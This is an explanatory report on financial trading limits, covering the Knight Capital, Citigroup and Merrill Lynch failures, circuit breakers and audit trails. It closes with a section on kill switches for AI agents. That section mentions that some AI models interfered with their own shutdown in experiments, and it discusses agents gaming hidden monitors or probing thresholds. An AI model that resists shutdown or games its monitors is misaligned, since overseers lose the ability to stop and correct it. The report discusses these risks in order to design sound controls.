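A limit's effect also depends on which holdings count towards it. If each company's holdings were counted separately, a trader could avoid a limit by dividing a large position among several companies. FIA's *Little News is Good News* (2026), a presentation by the futures industry's trade association, explains that traders must generally add together all the positions they control and those of any company in which they own at least 10 percent. In natural gas, however, the CFTC counts several markets separately. A trader can therefore hold 10,000 contracts under a nominal limit of 2,000: 2,000 that require delivery,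 2,000 that settle in cash on each of three exchanges, and the equivalent of 2,000 in privately negotiated swaps.

Traders can sometimes exceed a position limit and face a penalty only later. In September 2024 the CFTC fined a commodity firm $1.5 million, partly for holding more than 2,000 contracts in a natural gas market in the spring of 2023. According to FIA, the regulator also faulted the firm for having no adequate system to warn managers that it was nearing the limit. A firm that exceeds a limit by accident has still broken the rule. A position limit therefore blocks a trade before it is sent only when a firm or its broker programs a computer to enforce it.

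### Cost and delay

The SEC expected the Market Access Rule to cost 1,375 brokers a total of $114.4 million to introduce and $112.9 million a year to maintain. That averages about $83,000 per broker at the start and $82,000 a year afterwards. Firms that commented on the proposal gave much higher figures for technology alone. One expected to pay $500,000 to $1 million a year, another more than $1 million a year for an outside vendor's system, and a third more than $2 million to build what it needed.

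Part of the gap comes from comparing averages with the most expensive cases. The SEC assumed that most brokers already had most of the checks and that many would need only two or three days of programming. In its illustration, 5 percent of brokers would have to build a system from scratch, at about $270,000 each.

But the averages would be too low if even a small share of brokers faced bills as large as the ones the firms described. The SEC estimated that maintaining the technology would cost all brokers together $65 million a year. If 5 percent of them paid $1 million each, that alone would come to $69 million. Both sides made their forecasts before the rule took effect, so neither set of figures shows what brokers actually spent.

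There is even less evidence about delay. One firm warned that slower orders could destroy the business model of certain traders. The SEC agreed that the checks would probably slow orders and might make trading more expensive, but it did not measure the delay or estimate its cost. It decided that preventing unchecked access was worth the delay and possible expense.

### The rules in 2026

The Market Access Rule still applies, and only minor changes to it are under discussion. The Trade's *SEC eyes market structure shake-up with key Regulation NMS amendments* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the SEC proposed to scrap Rule 611, which makes brokers and exchanges send orders to whichever market shows the best price. The Market Access Rule mentions Rule 611 in an exemption for brokers that only pass orders between exchanges. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback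 of Core Regulation* (2026), lists the resulting changes to the Market Access Rule as "conforming amendments", which suggests that the checks would stay.

Federal position limits have also changed little, but exchanges still adjust their own. CME Group (2026) announced new spot-month limits for futures on the cryptocurrency ether, starting with the March 2026 contracts.

Brokers still make basic mistakes in applying the checks. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, describes several in its 2026 examination findings, *Market Access Rule*. Some firms set thresholds that were unreasonable for their business or could not show why they had chosen them. Some left certain types of order out of their price checks. Others let an exchange choose the thresholds, although the rule makes the broker responsible for choosing them.

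Some firms had no adequate procedure for approving a temporary increase in a customer's credit limit during the day, recording the reason, or making sure the limit went back down. If the hedge fund in the example had its limit raised to $20 million for one large trade and nobody reversed the change, every later check would use $20 million instead of the fund's normal limit. Firms also relied on separate control systems without looking at a customer's activity across all of them.

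FINRA does not say how many firms had each fault. It reports that better firms test whether their hard limits block orders, and adjust thresholds to how much of a security normally trades. At these firms, staff who release an order stopped by a soft limit must write down why, and a supervisor separately reviews the reason. Some other firms' records of the yearly review did not list which controls they had examined.

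## How have trading limits failed?

The Market Access Rule had applied for just over a year when Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost more than $460 million on trades nobody had meant to make. Outsiders know the details of such failures mainly from the orders regulators publish when they fine a firm. The orders against Knight, Citigroup and Merrill Lynch describe which limits each firm had and why they did not stop the trades. All three firms settled. Knight and Merrill Lynch neither admitted nor denied the findings, and Citigroup did not dispute the FCA's findings.

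### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main programs, a router called SMARS, split "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg. After that, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete.

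In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors. The code was meant to replace older code called Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated the older code. Over several days, technicians copied the new code onto seven of the router's eight servers. One technician missed the eighth, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work.

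The program opened on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders however many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. While staff searched for the fault, the router kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

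Within 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders had become more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had unintentionally bought $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight made over half of the trades.

Knight had limits, but most of them applied before orders reached the router. They checked the parent orders, which were normal. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a cap on order size would probably have blocked nothing even if Knight had placed it after the router. Knight needed a check there that compared the orders going in with the orders coming out. It also had a price limit, but that did not cover orders received before the market opened, and all 212 parent orders had arrived by then.

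The unwanted shares collected in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. This account had a limit of $2 million. The average pace that morning was:

($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) ÷ 2,700 seconds = about $2.5 million per second

At that pace the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. It also lacked the automatic limit on the whole firm's exposure that the Market Access Rule required.

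That left senior staff to supervise trading live. They saw the account filling up when the market opened, but their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so anyone looking at it had to know that $2 million was the maximum. The screen also lagged when trading was heavy, and the account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from.

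From about 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the event, as could a second technician's check. It made both judgements with hindsight, and an email about a function that Knight had abandoned nine years earlier might have meant little to the people who received it.

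### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Almost ten years later, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order system had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

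The trader checked the total, but a data feed was down and the system had replaced the missing index price with −1. The field the trader looked at therefore showed −58,000,000, which was close enough to the expected figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

At 08:56 a warning box appeared with 711 alerts. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large banks, attributes 65 of them to hard limits and the rest to soft ones. The box showed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss all the soft alerts without scrolling. One of these, at the bottom of the list, came from a $100 million soft limit on the whole basket. Because of the missing data, it showed no value, only a message that the system could not find one.

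The trader clicked "Override soft warnings". A second box then showed the value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

An algorithm began to sell the shares in small portions, on a schedule meant to last the rest of the day. At 09:07 the trader opened a separate risk screen, expecting to see the desk about $1.1 billion long. It showed a short position of $800 million, growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10:30, about 15 minutes after entering the order. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had intended. An index of European shares had fallen by just over 4 percent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

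The FCA's notice traces the basket through the firm's systems:

| What happened to the orders | Number of stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limits cancelled them at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system refused them | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed active until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

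The published totals differ because the regulators count at different points. The Prudential Regulation Authority reports that orders worth $196 billion reached the execution system. In its announcement of the fine, the FCA (2024) counts the seven refused orders as blocked, so it reports $255 billion blocked and $189 billion released. The execution system refused those seven because of missing data and markets closed for a holiday, so the refusals are weak evidence about the quality of the limits.

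### The limits Citigroup lacked

A hard limit on the total value of a basket would have cancelled the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since May 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion, but the firm had never extended it to the London desk.

London did have a hard limit of $2 billion on the order for each stock. In the basket that the trader meant to sell, the average order was about $166,000, so the limit was some 12,000 times too high to catch an ordinary slip. Even in the mistaken basket the average order was only $1.3 billion. Three days later Citigroup cut the limit to $250 million. That helps, but a limit on each stock is a poor substitute for a limit on the total:

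349 stocks × $2 billion = $698 billion

349 stocks × $250 million = $87 billion

The old limit could have let the entire $444 billion through if the trader had picked an index with more evenly sized companies, and the new one could still let $87 billion through. Citigroup made the more important fix on 13 May, when it gave London the $4 billion limit on the whole basket.

Citigroup also had a hard limit that compared each order with the stock's average daily trading, but it applied only to orders sent straight to an exchange. The FCA found that the limit would have cancelled every order in the basket if it had also covered orders sent to the algorithm.

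Live supervision worked no better than it had at Knight. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave and had handed the job to another desk at 08:48. That desk received 284 alerts in six seconds about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. As prices fell, its staff phoned other trading desks and read the newswires to find out what was happening to the market.

A second team was watching for signs of disorderly trading, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. The team sent an email at 09:31, 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled, and followed up four hours later after getting no reply.

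### Merrill Lynch's loose limits

Merrill Lynch had hard limits in roughly the right place, but set many of them so high that they rarely had any effect. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the firm disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and paid a $12.5 million penalty. In one stock, Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, although only about 79,000 changed hands each day, so a mistaken order for three months' worth of trading would have passed. Some strategies had a limit of 25 million shares, which the firm reduced to 50,000 after the investigation began.

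*Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges* (SEC Actions, 2016), a lawyer's summary of the order, gives two examples of the consequences. In April 2013 the firm used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99 percent in under two seconds. In September 2012 a trader sent an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once, and the price rose by 4 percent. The customer did want 200,000 shares, but spread over the day. A limit of 50,000 shares would have blocked the mistake while still allowing the customer's order only if it applied to each portion as it left for the exchange.

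According to the same summary, one of the firm's units had a hard limit of $250 million on most orders. Citigroup later adopted the same figure as its tighter limit, but for orders that an algorithm would feed into the market over hours, often in very large companies. $250 million is far too high to be an effective limit on an order that goes to the exchange in one piece, in a company the size of Qualys.

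A lower cap on order size would not have prevented every disruption. In May 2013 a Merrill Lynch trader was selling 400,000 shares of Anadarko Petroleum in the last minute of the day. The trader feared that part of the order was stuck and sent another for 150,000 shares, with instructions to sell aggressively. The price dropped from $90.24 to one cent, and the exchanges later cancelled every trade at $87.56 or below. *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq, 2016) puts the first order at about 12 percent of a normal day's trading, which is large but not extreme. A price limit protects more directly against such a drop, but the exchanges found that some of the firm's desks had missed the 2011 deadline for installing one.

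### Four kinds of failure

These cases involve four different faults, and each calls for a different repair.

| Failure | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| No limit at the right point | Knight checked orders before its router but not after it | Check the running total of what leaves the last program |
| A limit too loose to bind | Merrill Lynch allowed 5 million shares in a stock that traded 79,000 a day | Set the limit by how much of the stock normally trades |
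| A soft limit | Citigroup's trader dismissed 646 alerts with one click | Make the limit hard, or make it harder to dismiss |
| A limit enforced only by attention | Knight's $2 million account limit blocked nothing | Connect the limit to an automatic block |

A review of existing limits can easily miss one that was never built. When the Market Access Rule took effect, Knight's compliance staff listed the firm's controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that Knight complied. Three months later, in October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one desk traded on leftover test data. The firm repaired that desk's system but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

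Knight and Citigroup each had a suitable limit elsewhere in the firm. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their results breached a limit, and Citigroup's New York desk had its cap on baskets. Both firms knew how to build the control, so technical difficulty does not explain why it was missing.

A firm can also disable a limit by accident. In January 2021 Citigroup asked its technicians to switch off some checks in a router because another program already performed them. A software bug caused this change to disable the router's check for repeated orders as well. In May the router began sending orders for a single stock at about 600 a second, and generated more than a million before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup's own monitoring team, which depended on alerts from the disabled check.

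A limit that is too loose will still pass a test of whether it works. In its reviews, Merrill Lynch confirmed that its limits functioned as expected but did not consider whether the thresholds made sense. Firms also loosen limits over time. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a stock once its price moved by 5 percent. Staff raised this to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the 2022 error. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that a 5 percent setting would have suspended more and reduced the sales.

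Soft limits fail when traders get used to overriding warnings. After a smaller incident on the London desk in November 2020, a trader explained that the same warning box often appeared because of problems with market data. Frequent trivial warnings can lead to the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe among users of AI agents. In August 2020, Citigroup's auditors had also reported, after reviewing other desks, that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides in this order system were appropriate.

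Firms still have a reason to keep soft limits, because traders sometimes want to place an enormous order. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss a soft limit, such as retyping the order. Retyping might well have exposed the mistake at Citigroup, since the trader would have had to choose between the two boxes a second time. ESMA also expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, which is the check Knight lacked.

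Trading limits that work only if staff pay attention to them may be common. The Finnish Financial Supervisory Authority's *Thematic assessment on pre-trade controls implemented by investment service providers* (2025) found that firms generally had the required controls, but some left the controls and their alerts entirely to operational staff. At one firm, risk managers took no part. These findings rest on the firms' own replies, so they may make the firms look better than they are.

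### What the hard limits stopped

Citigroup's hard limits were badly set, but they cancelled 56 percent of the mistaken basket by value before any of it reached a market and before anyone noticed the error. The controls that ran during the selling then suspended another 37 percent. The trader, the two monitoring teams and the confirmation box stopped nothing until the fourteenth minute of trading.

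The limits were only part of the reason Citigroup sold no more than $1.4 billion. The algorithm was also designed to sell slowly. If the trader had chosen to sell everything at once, as happened with the Tyco order, much more of the $189 billion could have reached the exchanges before falling prices triggered any control. Exchanges also have limits, but the notices do not estimate how much those would have stopped.

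### The errors that nobody counts

Enforcement orders describe limits that failed, because when a limit works, the rejected trading order stays in the firm's private records and there is no loss for a regulator to investigate. Suppose one firm produces 1,000 badly mistaken trading orders a year and its limits stop 990, while another produces 20 and its limits stop 10. Ten errors reach the market from each firm, so they look the same from outside, although the first firm's limits catch 99 percent of errors and the second's catch half.

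Merrill Lynch asked exchanges to cancel clearly erroneous trades more than 200 times between July 2011 and October 2014, or more than once a week. That gives a rough idea of how many errors got past the firm's limits, but nobody has published how many the limits blocked.

Banking has the same gap. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280* (2025) reports a mistaken payment that two employees missed, including the one assigned to check it. A third caught it 90 minutes after it was posted, and no money left the bank. An internal report counted 10 such near misses of $1 billion or more at Citigroup in 2024 and 13 in 2023. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive public figures. The internal count also covers only payments that the bank had already processed, so it leaves out mistakes that an automatic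 limit rejected at once.

ESMA now expects trading firms to record how often each limit triggers. Those records would help, but they don't show how many errors were prevented, because some blocked orders are genuine and one mistake can set off many alerts. A single typing error at Citigroup produced 65 from hard limits alone. A count of zero is even harder to interpret. It might mean that nobody made a mistake, that the limit was too loose to catch one, or that the limit was switched off, as Citigroup's check for repeated orders was in early 2021.

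## Can a kill switch or circuit breaker act in time?

Some errors get past every check on individual orders, so markets also have ways to stop trading altogether. These range from a control at one firm to a rule that closes every US stock exchange. They act at very different speeds, and none undoes trades already made.

### Who can stop trading

The EU's RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have their own kill switch for cancelling open orders. Usually a person has to notice the fault, decide to act and then act, all of which takes time. Citigroup's trader took three and a half minutes to cancel everything after seeing the wrong position. At the average pace of selling that morning, about $340 million of shares would have been sold in that time.

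Cancelling orders also does not undo the trades a firm has already made. When Knight Capital finally stopped its router, it still had billions of dollars of shares to sell.

Brokers can cut off customers, and exchanges can cut off firms. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), Duffy described an automatic version at CME, the Chicago futures exchange he chaired. If a trading connection sent too many messages over a three-second window, CME's system rejected further messages until the rate fell. The control counted cancellations as well as new orders, so a firm with a runaway program might have been unable to cancel its orders when it most wanted to.

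Other stops apply to everyone who trades a particular contract or share, or to the whole market:

| Stop | What triggers it | How fast it acts and how long it lasts | Open orders and holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's kill switch | A person or program at the firm | Seconds to many minutes; lasts until the firm restarts | The firm cancels its orders but keeps its holdings |
| Futures pause (CME, 2010) | A chain of automatic sales about to push the price past a set distance | At once; 5 to 10 seconds | Nothing trades, but traders can cancel, change and add most orders |
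| Single-stock pause (US, 2015) | A price stuck at the edge of its permitted band | After 15 seconds; at least 5 minutes | Some exchanges hold orders and others return them to brokers |
| Market-wide halt (US) | The S&P 500 share index falls 7, 13 or 20 percent below the previous day's close | Automatically; 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20 percent | Holders cannot sell until exchanges reopen |

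### Five seconds in May 2010

The best-known success came from the futures pause during the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell sharply for no obvious reason. The E-mini, a future on the S&P 500, was one of the most heavily traded contracts. Many traders had placed stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically if the price drops to a set level.

According to Duffy, sellers pushed the E-mini down to 1,062 points at 2:45 p.m. New York time, which set off a stop order for 150 contracts. That sale took the price to 1,060.25 and set off more stop orders, which took it to 1,059. Another stop order took it to 1,056, where more were waiting. CME's system detected that the next sales would go beyond its 6-point limit and stopped matching orders for five seconds.

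During those seconds, the pause broke the chain of automatic sales and gave buyers time to place new orders. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had reached 1,097. The pause didn't stop the original seller. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51 as the market rose.

Duffy had an interest in praising CME's system, but the regulators' report, as FOW summarises it, also found that selling pressure eased after the pause. Nobody can know whether the price would have recovered without the pause.

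Individual shares kept falling because the exchanges had no common rule covering them. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders could still go to other exchanges, and at 2:47:54 an Accenture share sold for one cent. A stop at one exchange may therefore just move the selling to another with fewer buyers.

Five seconds may also be too short when prices are falling for a good reason, as a committee advising the regulators pointed out (FOW, *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*). In 2010 traders only had to notice that the price was too low, but after real news they have to work out a new price. Such halts are also hard to evaluate. *Breaking news* (Winkelmann and Yao, 2026) studies E-mini halts immediately after economic announcements and shows that the rules for triggering a halt make it harder to estimate how much the news itself moved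 the price.

### Nearly 1,300 halts in a day

After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced price bands for individual securities that apply on every exchange. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, explain how they worked. Each security's reference price was based on its average price over the previous five minutes. Shares of a large company with a reference price of $50 could trade between $47.50 and $52.50. If the lowest asking price stayed at $47.50 for 15 seconds, trading paused on every exchange for at least five minutes. The bands were twice as wide in the first 15 minutes of the trading day.

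On 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, the rule caused 1,278 halts. By the SEC's count, reported in InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 1,058 of these were in 327 exchange-traded products. Most of these products are ETFs, funds that hold a collection of shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange. Trading paused in 231 of the 926 ETFs that Gerig and Murphy examined. For 180 of those, the first pause came before 9:45, when the bands were at their widest.

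An ETF is hard to price when the shares it holds are not trading. The New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards kept nearly half of the underlying securities from trading there at the open, so one safeguard may have set off another. This can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though those shares opened on time.

The halts worked as designed, but problems arose when trading restarted. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*, from the US fund industry's trade body, criticizes exchanges for using different methods to set the reopening price and handle open orders. Some securities halted again within a minute. The exchange NYSE Arca limited how far the reopening price could move from the last price. The SEC's staff concluded that this limit slowed the recovery of funds whose prices had fallen too far and may have caused further halts, according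 to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

### The four halts of March 2020

Market-wide halts are much rarer. The 2010 crash did not trigger one, because the threshold was then 10 percent and the market fell about 9 percent. In 2012 regulators lowered the thresholds to 7, 13 and 20 percent, and nothing triggered them until the pandemic. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times:

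| Date in 2020 | Halt began | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The halts worked well mechanically. More than 9,000 securities stopped trading on time, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of each halt's end. About 5,000 options trades went through after the halts had begun and had to be cancelled.

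It is less clear whether the halts calmed investors. On three of the four days, the index ended below the level at which trading had stopped. The working group, made up of exchanges and advised by trading firms, concluded that the halts reduced volatility without causing harm. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022), which made the rules permanent, agreed that the halts did no apparent harm but found the evidence that they calmed the market inconclusive. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares share prices around the same halts and concludes that the overall effect was stabilising. Volatility and trading costs rose just after reopening, but investors also bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

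### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. The usual example is China, which in January 2016 introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 percent fall and a closure for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that on 4 January, the rule's first day, the market halted, reopened, and reached the 7 percent limit seven minutes later. On 7 January the whole session lasted half an hour, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

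The United States had a similar day in October 1997, when trading stopped after prices had fallen only 4.5 percent. Prices fell again when trading resumed, and the market closed early.

Chen and colleagues explain how this could happen even if nobody panics. Their model has two groups of investors. Optimists think shares are worth more and borrow money to buy extra, while pessimists lend to them. Suppose that, early in the day, optimists value a share at $100 and pessimists at $98.50, and that optimists own 90 percent of the wealth. Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average weighted by wealth:

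1 ÷ (0.9/100 + 0.1/98.50) = $99.85

Now suppose the market is about to close until the end of the day. An optimist who has borrowed money could not sell if bad news came, and might be unable to repay the loan. Optimists therefore sell until they have no debt, and pessimists have to be the buyers. The price drops to $98.50, no matter how little of the wealth the pessimists own. Because everyone can foresee this, selling starts before the price reaches the threshold.

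In the paper's main example, daily volatility peaks at about 3.2 percent without a breaker. With a breaker, it reaches 6 percent near the threshold early in the day and 4.5 percent late in the day, when a halt would leave investors stuck for less time. The breaker makes the very largest daily price swings less common but medium-sized ones more common. A regulator who sets the threshold using data from before the breaker existed will therefore underestimate how often it will trigger.

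The model's breaker closes the market for the rest of the day, so it fits China's 7 percent rule better than a 15-minute American halt. The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Xing and colleagues, 2024), also tests the theory on real trading. According to an MIT Sloan article on the research, it used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and found that as the market got closer to the next threshold, volatility and trading volume rose and sharp falls became more likely. Markets often become more volatile as they fall, however, so some of this might have happened without a breaker. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* found a similar pattern in Chinese index futures, where a price fall became more likely when a halt was imminent.

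By contrast, research by WFE, the international trade body for exchanges, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts and that prices became more informative afterwards. But three of those halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, which left very little time for a magnet effect to appear.

There is also a theoretical case for halts. *Circuit breakers and market runs* shows that a halt can prevent wasteful selling by investors who sell only because they fear that others will sell first, but that it does damage if investors need the money now. The authorities may be unable to tell which is happening. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude that a circuit breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It does more good when people are trading on mistaken beliefs and more harm when they are trying to reduce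 their risks.

In the MIT Sloan article, Hui Chen recommends setting wider thresholds in markets that normally move a lot, and looking for signs that trading has broken down instead of relying on the price alone. By that standard, Chen doubts that the March 2020 halts were necessary.

### Stops for AI agents

The Bank of England is considering similar stops for AI. In the June 2026 speech in which she called approval of every agent action unrealistic, Breeden also asked whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but she is concerned that many agents might react to the same event in the same way. Firms could then all sell at once even if each stayed within its own limits.

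This question had not yet led to a policy. The Bank is running simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Its partners are Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

Existing circuit breakers stop trading after a 7 percent fall, whoever is selling. Google DeepMind researchers have proposed stops that respond to the behaviour of AI agents instead. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical marketplace where agents hire and pay one another. Monitoring software would look for warning signs, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of computing power. The first response would be local, such as raising fees or capping requests from the agents involved. The last response would be to pause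 all non-essential activity until someone had identified the problem.

They also suggest slowing down interactions between agents in an emergency. Two agents that reply to each other every tenth of a second exchange 6,000 messages in ten minutes. With a compulsory five-second delay before each reply, they would exchange about 120, and a person could read enough to see what was going wrong. The delay would slow legitimate work by as much, which is a reason to keep it for emergencies.

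Tomašev and colleagues propose hiding the details of the monitoring from the agents so that the agents cannot game it, but this is untested. Stock exchanges publish their thresholds, and the magnet effect depends on traders knowing them. Secrecy might weaken the effect among agents, although they could learn roughly where a threshold lies by triggering it a few times.

A system-wide pause also needs somebody with the power to impose it. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three settings. A company that runs all the agents can stop them all. On a platform shared by several companies, no single company can do this, so the companies need to agree on rules beforehand. On the open internet there is no central authority, and a company can stop only its own agents. Other companies' agents would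 carry on, much as trading in Accenture did on other exchanges in 2010.

### Stopping halfway through a task

Stopping an agent can do harm if the task is half finished. Suppose an agent is moving $10 million of a pension scheme's money from one share fund to another. It has sold all $10 million of the old fund and bought $4 million of the new one when somebody uses the kill switch. The other $6 million is left in cash. If share prices rise by 3 percent before anyone invests it, the scheme misses out on $180,000.

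A safe stopping state is a point where the task can wait without the harm growing. Designers can create more of these points by dividing the work. If the agent sells $500,000 of holdings at a time and reinvests the money before selling more, a stop between portions leaves nothing in cash. A stop partway through a portion leaves at most $500,000 in cash, and a 3 percent rise in prices would then cost $15,000. Designers can also order the steps so that a stop at any point loses nothing. For example, an agent that moves customer records should copy them, check the copy and only then delete the originals.

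Letting an agent finish part of its task before stopping makes sense only if the agent is working properly. A faulty agent may need to stop immediately, and a person or a separate program then has to complete or reverse the interrupted step. Some work cannot stop at all. If an agent controls a hospital's heating, something simpler has to take over when the agent is shut off, just as shutdown equipment in a chemical plant moves valves to positions engineers chose beforehand.

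The stop also has to reach everything the agent has started. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may have delegated parts of its task, so the system must track those parts and be able to stop them too. Some AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, so the stop should work without the agent's cooperation, for example by revoking its access to accounts and tools.

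The ETF halts of 2015 showed that restarting needs as much planning as stopping. Tomašev and colleagues call for safe ways to resume work when a stop proves unnecessary. In the pension example, prices and balances may have changed during the stop, and if a colleague has already bought the missing $6 million of shares, an agent that continued from its old plan would buy them again.

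## What does review after the trade find, and how late?

Brokers, exchanges and regulators rely on post-trade surveillance to catch manipulation that gets past checks on individual orders. A program scans the records and raises an alert when it finds a suspicious pattern. An analyst decides which alerts to pursue, and investigators try to find out who placed the orders and why. If the evidence is strong enough, a regulator or prosecutor brings a case.

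### What the records contain

The main US records for shares and options are in the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 600 billion per trading day, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). An event is any step in the life of an order, such as a broker receiving, passing on, changing or cancelling it.

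Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 10,000 shares and the broker sends half to each of two exchanges. Each firm records the time and assigns its own reference number to the order. The CAT's operator matches these numbers to rebuild the whole order. Each customer also has a code that is meant to stay the same at every broker, so an investigator can see when the same customer bought through one broker and sold through another.

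An older system, known as "blue sheets", covers only completed trades, so it is of little use for finding manipulators who work by cancelling orders.

The CAT has gaps too. It no longer holds customers' names, so investigators have to ask the broker who is behind a code. A foreign customer who shows different identity documents to different brokers may get several codes. The CAT also leaves out futures, which have separate records.

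Accurate clocks matter because investigators often need to know which order came first. A rule the SEC proposed in November 2026 would require firms to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms' clocks could still differ by up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for a fast algorithm to send 100 orders.

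Regulators also have to wait for the data. Firms report each day's events by 8 a.m. the next day, and regulators can see the raw data a day later. Firms then correct their errors, and the corrected and linked version is due six days after the trade. Brokers and exchanges can search their own records sooner, but they see only part of what a customer does.

### Who should run the audit trail?

The SEC proposed the CAT in May 2010, three weeks after the Flash Crash, and the exchanges reported that it was complete in July 2024. In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $56 million a year, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 was $248 million. Cost-cutting brought the 2026 budget down to $156 million.

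Exchanges and brokers have fought over how to divide the cost of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down one funding plan, mainly because the SEC had not justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. The SEC has since approved a two-year replacement, according to *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and fund it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same information as before (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). The public can comment until 25 January 2027, so the existing arrangement still applies. Congressional funding might end the argument over who pays, but surveillance would then depend on the federal budget.

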